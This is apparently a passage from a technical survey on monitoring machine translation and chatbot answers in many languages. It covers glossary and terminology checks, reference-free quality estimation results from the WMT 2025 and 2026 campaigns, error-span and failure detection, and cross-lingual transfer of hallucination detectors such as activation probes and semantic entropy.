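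Semenov and colleagues had called for term scores to be compared with human judgement. *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods* (Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen, 2026) did this for English to Finnish, with 100 sentences and five systems. Term accuracy scores didn't match the human evaluators' judgements of whether the terms were correct. Neither did scores from TERm, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference and doubles the penalty for edits to terms. An LLM judge's answers were closer to the evaluators', though they didn't match on every question.

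Part of the problem is that some translation systems force the glossary term into the output, so they always score 100% on term accuracy, even when the term is in the wrong place. Other systems can ignore an entry that doesn't suit the sentence, but they lose marks when they do. For example, the Finnish government's glossary has an entry for "presenting official of the Government", but an ordinary sentence may need only "presenting official". The test was deliberately hard, with invented brand names and term lists written for human translators, so term accuracy would probably agree better with human judgements if the glossary were cleaner.

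Dahan and colleagues built TermJudge, a metric that combines a string check with an LLM judge. It accepts any translation of a term that matches the glossary after lemmatising. Otherwise, GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the translation is an error and, if so, which of 13 kinds. The penalty is 1 point for a paraphrase and 4 for an untranslated term. If the translation isn't an error, the model then checks whether the change of wording makes sense in the document. Switching to an acronym after the first mention is acceptable, but switching between synonyms for no reason counts as an inconsistency. The document's score is the average penalty over all term uses.

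TermJudge agreed with expert ratings more closely than ten other metrics did on biomedical texts that ten systems had translated from English into French. French is an easy case, though, because the judge model was trained on a great deal of French medical writing.

### Languages without an agreed term

Most of the languages in these campaigns have plenty of text, a working lemmatiser and an organisation that maintains terminology, but glossaries still took work to compile. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for example, publishes separate English and Chinese glossaries, which are in different orders and have different numbers of entries. The organisers couldn't match them up, so they had GPT-4.1 extract pairs of terms from the reports and then corrected the list by hand. A low-resource language may have no list to start from and few specialists to correct one.

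Research on specialised terms in smaller languages has mostly relied on terms already set by experts or official documents. Oncevay, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used government publications to build a glossary of tax and financial terms in seven languages, including Haitian Creole, and found that models had trouble with specialised tax terms. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports on a competition in translating scientific texts from English into Turkish. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations with a glossary, but models were still well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology.

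Sometimes a language has no established term to check against. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) describes translators checking French terms by hand in subjects from bionanotechnology to Gothic architecture. They did this partly so that the French text could be translated into France's regional languages, which will probably need new terms. The translators found the web less useful as evidence of usage because so much of it is now low-quality machine-generated text. In a language with few web pages, a handful of machine translations could make an invented term look established.

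When a language has no settled translation for a technical term, a monitor can't check whether the model's translation is right, but it can flag the term as unsettled. It can collect the technical terms in the source texts, along with the model's translations, and send each new term to a specialist who speaks the language. The specialist decides once which translation to prefer and which variants to accept, and the team adds the decision to its glossary. This takes much less work than reviewing every answer, because the same terms keep coming back. If 10,000 answers contain 300 different terms, the specialist makes 300 decisions, and can start with the terms where a mistake would do most harm, such as the names of drugs and legal rights.

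Until the specialist has decided which term is better, the monitor can check that the service uses the same one throughout. A patient who reads two names for one medicine may think there are two medicines. The service can also print the original English term in brackets the first time it uses the translation, so that a doctor or lawyer who knows that term can tell what the translation refers to.

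When a term has no glossary entry, TermJudge takes the model's most frequent translation in the document as the standard. The judge checks that translation and replaces it if it is wrong. A term that occurs only once always goes to the judge, because there is no other translation to compare it with. This fallback could help in a language with some established terminology, but it is riskier in languages such as Amharic and Hausa. GPT-4's writing in both was too poor for ul Islam and colleagues to use, and a judge with the same weakness may accept an invented word. Before relying on a judge, the team should test it on about a hundred terms that a specialist has already marked as right or wrong.

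All these checks start from a term in a source text. When a chatbot answers a question directly in Polish or Swahili, there is no source text, so the monitor has no term to look up. In that case, the glossary can list known wrong translations alongside the right ones, and the monitor can search answers for the wrong ones. This catches only mistakes that somebody has already seen, so reviewers in each language have to supply the list.

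## Scoring translations without a reference

A glossary check covers only the terms on its list, so a translation can pass it and still leave out a sentence or turn a warning into a recommendation. Quality estimation (QE) scores the whole translation against its source text.

### How QE models work

COMETKiwi, one of the best QE models at WMT in 2022, uses an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning instead of writing more text. The encoder reads the source and the translation together, and a final layer converts the result into a score. COMETKiwi learned to score from translations that people had rated for earlier WMT campaigns.

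MetricX, from Google, works in a similar way but starts from a much larger language model. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, took Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced the part that writes text with one that outputs a score. They fine-tuned it first on ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, and then on a mix of those ratings and error-based scores from professional translators. Some of the worst failures are rare in ordinary data, so they added artificial examples, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. The input also includes the names of both languages and, for languages with several major dialects, the country.

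Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, but the ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs and the professional scores only seven. In every other language, MetricX depends on cross-lingual transfer. More human labels may not be enough. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 report on a Cohere translation model, found that training an error detector on human labels alone barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent. The developers used labels from a strong LLM judge instead.

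A prompted LLM judge needs no training. GEMBA, introduced in 2023, prompts a model such as GPT-4 to score the translation. The organisers of WMT's 2025 evaluation task used a similar prompt, which names the two languages, includes both texts and requests a whole number from 0 to 100. This works in any language the model can handle, but the operator pays for a call to a large model each time.

Other QE models also mark where the errors are. xCOMET, an encoder, gives an overall score and labels each piece of the translation as correct or as part of an error. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) notes that GEMBA-MQM gets error spans by prompting GPT-4. But prompted models are bad at giving an error's position. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) prompted four models for the position and wording of each error, and at least 80%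 of the positions didn't match the wording. They had to search the text for the quoted words instead. That search can fail if the wrong word or comma occurs several times, which was true of 21% of the error spans in one English-to-German test set. GemSpanEval, a second model by Juraska and colleagues, therefore adds neighbouring words to the quotation until it matches only one place.

### The human scales

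Researchers test these models against human annotations, mostly on two scales. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators mark each error span and record what kind of error it is and whether it is major or minor. A formula then gives the score:

score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors)

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators mark each error span as major or minor without naming the kind of error, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

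If "Non parliamo italiano" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and an annotator marks "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, the MQM score is −6. A whole page with six minor errors also scores −6, although most readers would prefer the page. An ESA annotator can allow for length when choosing the overall score, but two annotators may choose very different numbers for the same errors.

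Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on both scales with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often require 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the ESA results for individual languages and domains fell below that, as did the MQM results. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two rounds of human MQM scores agreed about as well as chance or worse. The usual requirement may be too strict for a task this subjective, but a team that collects only one set of labels in Hindi can't tell whether a detector scored badly because of its own errors or the annotator's.

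An LLM judge can help find faulty annotations. In both Hindi and Thai, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more closely with one round of annotations than with the other, which suggests that one round was faulty. A third person could then recheck a sample.

### Why one language pair isn't enough

Much of the early research on hallucination detectors for translation used a single language pair, German to English. In 2023 Dale and colleagues released HalOmi, a dataset with human labels for hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions. The directions differ in script and resource level, and the labels cover whole sentences and individual words. They retested existing detectors on this data and found that most conclusions drawn from one language pair did not hold across the others. A detector's rank on German to English is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work for a language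 such as Yoruba.

### Scoring translations at WMT in 2025

The 2025 evaluation task tested this on a larger scale, with 16 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues used source texts that a program had picked as hard to translate, in passages longer than a sentence, and collected output from about 20 translation systems per pair. The table gives average results for some of the raters on the 14 pairs that had reference translations:

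| Rater | What it reads | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
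| Sentinel | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The third column measures how well a rater agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better. Guessing would score about 0.5. The last column measures how often the rater and an annotator agree on which of two translations of the same text is better, or that they are equally good. This column matters more for a monitor, which has to judge individual outputs.

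The sentinels are deliberately limited scorers that show how much of a score comes from irrelevant clues. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotator scored as equal. Ordering every pair at random would score about 0.40, so even the best QE result in the table, 0.533, is only modestly better.

GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other rater in the table, but on single translations it did no better than a sentinel that had no access to the source text. One likely reason is that its scores are whole numbers, so many translations tie. These ties matter little over hundreds of texts, but they make it hard to rank two translations of the same text. GEMBA-v2 uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but combines ten judgements, which probably produces finer distinctions.

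Lavie and colleagues had not expected chrF to beat every QE model at scoring single translations. chrF only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. They suggest that the harder texts, longer passages and wider range of languages may be responsible, but leave the question open. The result is little help for live monitoring, because chrF needs a reference.

The translation-only sentinel beat COMETKiwi on both measures. Many bad translations read badly, so a program can spot them without looking at the source. This is worrying for a hallucination monitor, which mainly needs to catch text that reads well. CoDrift, one of the task's challenge sets, contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. Teams should therefore test a QE model on such cases before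 using it to detect hallucinations, since a good average score doesn't show that it will catch them.

Some of the raters also did badly because developers had tuned translation systems to score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, MetricX-25-QE's figure for ranking systems rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't monitor a model with the metric that its developers used in training.

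Another challenge set, SSA-MTE, covers 11 language pairs between African languages and English, French or Portuguese. Most raters had a rank correlation with human scores below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, it was about 0.1. With a correlation that low, an operator can learn almost nothing about a translation from its QE score.

### Marking where the errors are

The length of the error spans a detector has to find varies by language pair. In English-to-Maasai translations, annotators often marked the whole segment as wrong, frequently because the text was hallucinated. In Czech-to-German and English-to-Italian translations, most marks were short and isolated.

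The organisers measured the overlap between the characters a rater marked and those the first annotator marked. They pooled all the characters in a language before calculating F1 (micro-F1), and gave half credit if the rater found an error but got its severity wrong. These are the results (in %) for the two strongest submissions and for a second human annotator:

| | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second human |
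| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Maasai | 35.4 | 28.3 | 93.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 | 4.6 | 78.0 |
| English to Serbian | 18.2 | 10.9 | 60.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4.1 | 9.0 | 36.9 |
| Czech to German | 10.0 | 15.1 | 35.0 |
| English to Chinese | 6.1 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| English to Japanese | 5.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 |

GemSpanEval had the best average over all 16 pairs, but it was only 13.5%, even though this version could also read the reference translation where there was one. Lavie and colleagues give the second annotator's average as 47%, but the results they list for the 14 pairs with a second annotator average 40%. GemSpanEval averages 13% on those 14 pairs, so the human average was at least three times as high.

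The gap is much smaller in Chinese and Japanese, but mainly because the two annotators rarely marked the same characters. Testing a detector against labels that people can't reproduce can't show that it works well. A team monitoring Japanese may do better with a yes-or-no label for each output than with error spans.

The high human score in Maasai also needs careful interpretation. One paragraph rejected in full contains as many characters as dozens of small errors, so pooling the characters mostly measures whether both annotators rejected the same paragraphs. Almaghout and colleagues found very low agreement on overall scores in Maasai, even between people.

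On average, GemSpanEval had 28% precision and 11% recall. AIP, which prompts OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, found more errors (20% recall) but raised more false alarms (10% precision), even though its prompt instructed the models to mark only what they were confident was wrong. Neither is accurate enough to correct text unsupervised, but either could show a reviewer where to look first.

These percentages also depend on how the organisers calculated F1. When they calculated it for each translation and then averaged the scores, AIP came first with 30%, and the second human reached 72%. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) points out that the field has no established way to measure error-span detection, so two published F1 scores may not be comparable.

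LLM judges detect some kinds of translation error better than others. Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with professional annotators on older MQM data for English to German and Chinese to English. On mistranslations, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the agreement between two people (an F1 of 0.35 against 0.37). On omissions, people reached 0.36 and Gemini 0.30, but DeepSeek-V3.1 reached only 0.06. A team concerned about warnings being left out of translations should test its judge on omissions separately, because a combined score for all errors would hide a weakness like DeepSeek's.

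### Finding translations that failed completely

An operator may not need exact spans if the monitor can catch the worst outputs. Lavie and colleagues tested this by treating every translation with an ESA score below 10 as a failure. For each rater and language they picked the threshold that gave the best F1 (in %):

| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
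| Second human | 98 | 86 | 78 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 73 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 74 | 39 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| Polyic-3 | 81 | 33 | 67 | 48 | 15 | 12 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 29 | 25 | 47 | 13 | 14 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

Claude 4 seems to do better in Egyptian Arabic (77%) than in Bhojpuri (61%), but the reverse is true. F1 has a floor that depends on how common failures are. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of translations that failed. If that share is b, then

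F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

A rater that flags every translation gets an F1 of 76% if about 61% of the translations are failures. Many raters scored exactly 76% in Egyptian Arabic, including the sentinel, which had no access to the translations, so their best threshold was probably one that flagged nearly everything. Claude 4 scored 77%, which is hardly better. In Bhojpuri the weakest raters scored 18%, so flagging everything would score no higher than that, and Claude 4's 61% means it could tell many of the failures from acceptable translations. A team should work out the score for flagging everything in each language before comparing F1 between them.

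Almaghout and colleagues attribute the problem in Arabic to translations in the wrong variety. About 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which is close to the failure rate implied by the floor. The annotators consistently scored these 0, and agreement among them was above 0.90 in every domain. Despite an explicit instruction to score such cases as 0, the four LLM judges gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate. The judges' agreement with the annotators was negative.

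The Serbian failures were often written in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and the Bhojpuri ones often mixed languages. A simple program that checks for Cyrillic letters would catch many of the Serbian failures that GEMBA-v2 missed. Telling Egyptian from standard Arabic takes a dialect classifier or a native speaker, and labelled data for dialects is scarce. The error-detection task described in *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* had only about 1,100 training sentences of dialectal Arabic.

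No single rater was best in every language. Polyic-3, a trained encoder, beat Claude 4 by 6 points in Bhojpuri but trailed it by 40 in Serbian, so a team could gain by using different detectors for different languages. In Russian, even the second human scored no better than the source-only sentinel, so the test there can't show which detector works. All the figures are somewhat inflated, because the organisers chose each threshold using the same human scores they tested it on.

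Once a monitor has flagged a translation, the service can try to repair it. A separate WMT task tested this on translations from English into six languages. The best entry used each translation's quality score to choose an open model to translate the text again. This slightly improved the average score in all six languages. Another entry by the same participant blanked out the marked errors and had a model fill the gaps, which lowered the score in all six. The organisers measured the improvement with COMETKiwi, an automatic metric, so a service should have people check a sample before relying on automatic repairs.

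### Whether equal quality gets equal scores

*XQ-MEval* found a scoring bias between languages, which is a problem for any shared threshold. The researchers controlled translation quality to measure this bias, because in ordinary test data the translations into one language may really be worse. They took good translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages, including German, Japanese, Lao and Sinhala, and used GPT-4o to insert major errors: additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text. Native speakers removed errors that didn't meet the guidelines, and the researchers then combined up to five of the remaining errors in each sentence. MQM deducts 5 points for each of these errors, so a German and a Lao sentence with two errors each should both score −10.

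The automatic scores were higher in some languages than in others, and they also fell faster in some languages as errors were added. The second difference is harder to correct, because adding a fixed amount to one language's scores wouldn't remove it. Suppose a perfect translation scores 0.90 in two languages, but each major error lowers the score by 0.06 in the first and 0.02 in the second. A monitor that flags scores below 0.79 would catch a translation with two major errors in the first language but miss one with five in the second.

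In this example, the proposed normalisation would have to adjust the spread of each language's scores as well as their average. Normalisation made comparisons between translation systems fairer, but it needs translations of known quality in every language. The data covers nine languages, and for three of them (Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese), only one native speaker was available to check the errors.

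Normalising scores also can't make a detector better at separating good translations from bad ones within a language. Across all nine languages, the 2022 version of COMETKiwi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the known quality of simulated translation systems, but only 0.44 for single translations. As at WMT, scores can be reliable when averaged over many texts but unreliable individually.

### The 2026 campaign

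The WMT (2026) evaluation task had three parts: error spans, scores and a new yes-or-no judgement of whether a segment is free of errors. Annotators switched to contrastive ESA, in which they see three translations of the same text side by side before scoring them. This should make it easier to tell good translations from slightly better ones. The organisers dropped English to Korean because they couldn't get human evaluations for it, so the shortage of annotators affects larger languages too.

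Even people find it difficult to decide that a text has no errors. On the 2025 ESA data, Almaghout and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on which segments were error-free with an F1 of only 0.47. The four LLM judges had F1 scores from 0.05 to 0.37. In a long passage, one reader may see a small flaw where another sees a matter of taste, so an operator should first decide which flaws are serious enough to hold back a translation.

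Entries to the 2026 task show how few resources a team now needs to build a QE system. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4.1 mini, with no fine-tuning, for all three tasks. The system checks each translation in three passes, merges the errors it finds and marks the segment error-free if none are left. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) used GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and asked only for a score. Scoring the whole test set, with 21 language pairs and many translation systems in each, took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

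Garland and Berger had real annotated data for only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German. They expected the right threshold to shift under the new annotation method, so they looked for prompts whose accuracy stayed fairly stable as the threshold moved, even if their best result was slightly lower. This is a sensible way to choose a detector for languages without labelled data, but it assumes any shift will be small.

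The two researchers had no labels for Northern Sámi, and neither speaks the language. They took 2,000 existing segments, treated 1,000 as error-free and damaged the rest with random punctuation, missing or added words, and pieces of the source text. They say this is nowhere near equivalent to real test data. A detector that catches random words may still accept a fluent mistranslation. They also submitted a version with a newer model for Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, because they couldn't tell from their own tests whether newer models judge very small languages better.

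### Answers without a source text

QE models need a source text with the same meaning as a correct output. When a chatbot names Albemarle as the capital of Irion County, the only source text is the question, which doesn't contain the answer. Supplying a reference document helps, but an ordinary QE model would still be the wrong tool, because it would score a one-line answer based on a ten-page document as a translation with nearly everything missing. The check has to test whether the document supports the answer, not whether the two are equivalent.

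Results from translation are also likely to be too optimistic for open questions. The translation-only sentinel did fairly well because bad translations often read badly. A wrong answer to an open question can read as well as the right one, as with "Albemarle" and "Mertzon", so a detector that relies partly on awkward wording would lose that clue.

The method for testing detectors carries over better. Two people can mark errors in a chatbot's Bhojpuri answers as they do in translations, and their agreement shows how well a detector can be expected to do. The team can also calculate the F1 score a detector would get by flagging everything. It should test whether its LLM judge accepts correct answers in the wrong dialect, since the judges in the Arabic test did so despite clear instructions.

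UvA-MT, an entry to the 2025 task based on Gemma 3, scored each translation by the average probability that the model assigned to its tokens. This QE method doesn't need a source text, so it can also score an answer to a question. UvA-MT had the lowest overall average of the main entries in the 14 language pairs with references, but it reached 69% F1 at finding failed Serbian translations, close to Claude 4's 73%. A low probability can reveal that a text is in an unexpected script, but the method will miss a false answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

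## Training one detector for all languages or one for each

When an answer comes without a source text, a detector can look for low token probabilities, examine the model's internal state, compare several answers to the same question or check the answer against a reference article. These methods need different data, so adding a language takes more work with some than with others.

### How the detectors work

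A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A classifier can learn to predict from these activations whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Datta and colleagues took two sets of activations from the last layer at the first token of the answer. One set came from the attention component, which combines information from earlier words, and the other from the fully connected component, which processes each position separately. For each set, they trained a small neural network on answers already marked right or wrong.

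An activation detector needs little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell models don't provide. The detector is also specific to the model, so a team that switches models usually has to retrain it in every language.

Other methods ask the model the same question many times, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. Datta and colleagues generated one answer with randomness turned off and 20 more with it turned on. They then scored the first answer with two existing methods. SelfCheckGPT, in the version they used, measures how typical the answer's wording is of the other 20. Semantic entropy sorts the 20 answers into groups with the same meaning, adds up the probability P of each group, and calculates

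entropy = −Σ P × ln P

Suppose the 20 answers about Irion County are equally probable. If 18 name Mertzon and two name Albemarle, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers are spread evenly over five towns, it is 1.61.

Both methods work without labelled examples, but they need 20 extra answers per question and miss errors that the model repeats. If the model wrongly names Albemarle every time, the entropy is zero. Spelling can also cause false alarms. Bengali has more than one way to write "Kingstown", and SelfCheckGPT would treat two spellings as a disagreement. Semantic entropy should group them, but only if the model that compares meanings works well in Bengali.

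Span classifiers compare an answer with a reference text and mark the words that are wrong. For their classifier, ul Islam and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, which normally processes each word using only the words before it. They removed that restriction so that each word's label could also depend on the words after it. Span classifiers work on text from any model, but they need a reference that covers the question.

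### Three ways to train on five languages

Datta and colleagues trained activation detectors for the four open models and five question sets they had used to measure accuracy. For each set, they trained a separate detector on 80% of the answers (about 2,000 per language) and tested it on the rest. The training answers came from the language being tested, from English alone or from all the languages together. These are the AUROC scores of the attention-based detector on questions about capitals, averaged over the four models:

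| Training data | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

When trained and tested on the same language, the detector performs somewhat worse outside English. The version that reads fully connected activations dropped slightly less, with an AUROC 6% lower in Bengali than in English and 11% lower in Urdu. When trained only on English, the attention-based detector scored 35% lower in Urdu than in English, which is close to guessing. Training on all five languages eliminated nearly all of this drop.

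Detectors trained only on English can also fail in high-resource languages. On questions about countries, the fully connected detector's AUROC in German fell from 0.90 when it was trained on German to 0.57 when it was trained on English. The drop was smaller in Bengali, from 0.82 to 0.64. So a team can't assume that a detector trained on English will work in German just because German has plenty of text.

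Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified example in which the activation is a single number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but the English rule would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

In the actual results, the English detector's AUROC on Urdu answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 across the four models, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. What the detector learned from English is therefore of very little use for judging Urdu answers. Reversing its scores would fix the problem only if Urdu reversed the English pattern, in which case the AUROC would be near 0.

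Training only on English lowered the detectors' performance less on multiple-choice questions. For science questions, the attention-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70 in German and from 0.64 to 0.62 in Bengali. One likely reason is that these answers begin with A, B, C or D in every language, so the detector reads activations at a token that also appeared in its training data, whereas an Urdu answer about a capital begins with a piece of an Urdu word. Reading up to ten tokens instead of one helped the English-trained detector a little, but its AUROC on capitals in Urdu stayed below 0.6 for two of the three models tested.

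The success of joint training doesn't prove that the languages share a signal, because a neural network can learn to recognise the language from the activations and apply a different rule to each one. Such a detector might fail in a language it wasn't trained on. Datta and colleagues didn't test this, since the training data for their joint detectors always included answers in the language being tested.

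Joint training also didn't reduce the amount of labelling needed. The joint detector was trained on as many Urdu examples as the Urdu-only one, plus those in the other four languages, and did slightly worse.

### Whether detectors are robust in smaller languages

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer much less than the models themselves in low-resource languages. On capitals, for example, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the fully connected detector's AUROC was only 6% lower. They express this comparison as a ratio, called TPHR:

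TPHR = log₁₀(difference in accuracy from English / difference in AUROC from English)

A TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. Mistral-24B's accuracy on capitals was 51 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the detector's AUROC differed by 1 point (0.01), so TPHR is log₁₀(51), or about 1.7.

The two scales have different baselines. Guessing gets almost no capitals right, but it gives a detector an AUROC of 0.5. A fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70 therefore removes a third of the detector's advantage over guessing, although the score itself drops by only an eighth.

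TPHR is also unstable when the detector's scores in the two languages are close. If the AUROC for Mistral-24B had differed by 3 points instead of 1, TPHR would have dropped from 1.7 to 1.2. Differences of that size can arise by chance, because the scores typically varied by about 2 points when the researchers repeated the training with different random splits.

Worse, a useless detector can get a good TPHR. A detector that guesses at random in both languages has the same AUROC in each, which Datta and colleagues count as strong robustness. SelfCheckGPT came close to guessing on humanities questions in Bengali, with an AUROC of 0.53, yet its average TPHR was 0.68. The fully connected detector had a higher AUROC of 0.62 but an average TPHR of only 0.15.

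A fairer comparison measures how much of the margin over guessing disappears. For the multiple-choice questions, guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. For capitals and countries, the table below treats it as zero. It shows the share of the English margin lost in each language, using the averages for the four models and the fully connected detector with same-language training:

| | Loss in the models' accuracy | Loss in the detector's AUROC |
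| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals, Bengali | 64% | 17% |
| Capitals, Urdu | 66% | 31% |
| Countries, Bengali | 64% | 6% |
| Countries, Urdu | 65% | 15% |
| Science, Hindi | 53% | 33% |
| Science, Bengali | 53% | 47% |
| Humanities, Hindi | 49% | 45% |
| Humanities, Bengali | 59% | 59% |

The detectors' performance drops less than the models' on questions about capitals and countries, but about as much on humanities questions. Whether the detectors are more robust therefore depends on the kind of question, and the claim that they are applies only to detectors trained on data in the language being tested.

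The weakest results come from Mistral-7B. Its detector's AUROC in Bengali was 0.52 on science and 0.51 on humanities, even with Bengali training. The model got 23% of the Bengali science questions right, about what guessing would give. If a model is guessing, whether it picks the right letter is luck and can't be predicted from its activations, so more labelled data wouldn't help. The operator needs a better model, or has to stop offering that kind of answer in Bengali. With Llama-70B, the same type of detector scored 0.75 on science in Bengali, 0.83 in Hindi and 0.84 in English.

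Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because it is a simpler task than generating text. The model has to choose each token from a huge vocabulary, while the detector chooses between two labels. They support this by showing that the model's choices become much more spread out in low-resource languages, but the detector's do not. This shows that the detector stays confident, but not that it stays accurate.

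The labels also add some uncertainty to the scores. String matching often rejected correct capitals with variant spellings, so a detector that classified those answers as correct would score lower. A detector could also score higher by learning which answers string matching tends to reject. That might help explain why the scores on countries were higher in German (0.90) than in English (0.84).

### Options without labels in the language

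A team with no labelled Urdu answers can use an English-trained activation detector or compare repeated answers. The tests by Datta and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The last row shows what labels in the language would add:

| AUROC | Capitals, Bengali | Capitals, Urdu | Countries, Bengali | Countries, Urdu | Science, Bengali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-trained, attention | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
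| SelfCheckGPT | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Same-language, attention | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Both repeated-answer methods beat the English-trained detector on short factual answers but did worse than it on science questions. The model was prompted to answer the science questions with a letter and a short explanation, so its repeated answers could differ in wording even when it chose the same letter.

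Generating fewer answers would reduce computation, but it may make SelfCheckGPT less reliable. Datta and colleagues report that results barely changed between 10, 15 and 20 answers. Their figures support this for semantic entropy, but not for SelfCheckGPT with the Mistral models. With Mistral-7B on English capitals, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.71 with 20 answers but averaged only 0.58 over the three settings, so it must have been much lower with 10 answers, 15 answers or both.

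### When English training does carry over

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found that English training can work in Arabic, depending on the model. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA in both languages and had GPT-4o label the answers. Their detector reads how much the activations and attention patterns change from layer to layer, along with the token probabilities. These are its AUROC scores for the six models:

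| | Arabic test, Arabic training | Arabic test, English training | English test, English training | English test, Arabic training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

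With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English did as well as one trained on Arabic, but with SILMA it did worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models built mainly for Arabic represent English and Arabic less similarly than broadly multilingual models do, but the only two such models tested, ALLaM and SILMA, are too few to establish this. With Aya, transfer between the languages worked in one direction and largely failed in the other.

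The better results may be partly due to how the data was prepared. Token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic, so the researchers rescaled each feature separately in each language to give it the same distribution in both. This requires a batch of Arabic answers but no labels, so it is easy to try. It assumes that the two distributions should match, which may be wrong if the model makes many more errors in one language. Using the method without testing it on a labelled sample is also risky, because unlabelled answers would not show whether a model behaves like Phi-4-mini or like SILMA.

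The type of question in the training data can matter as much as the language. Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the Arabic TruthfulQA. For three of the six models, these detectors did worse than detectors trained on English answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Training data in the users' language may therefore be of little use if its questions are unlike the ones users ask.

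Detectors transferred better in a study of Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, made artificial Hinglish by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi passages and questions with English ones. Three models then answered the questions from the passages. Detectors trained on English reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish, and those trained on Hindi reached 0.94 to 0.99.

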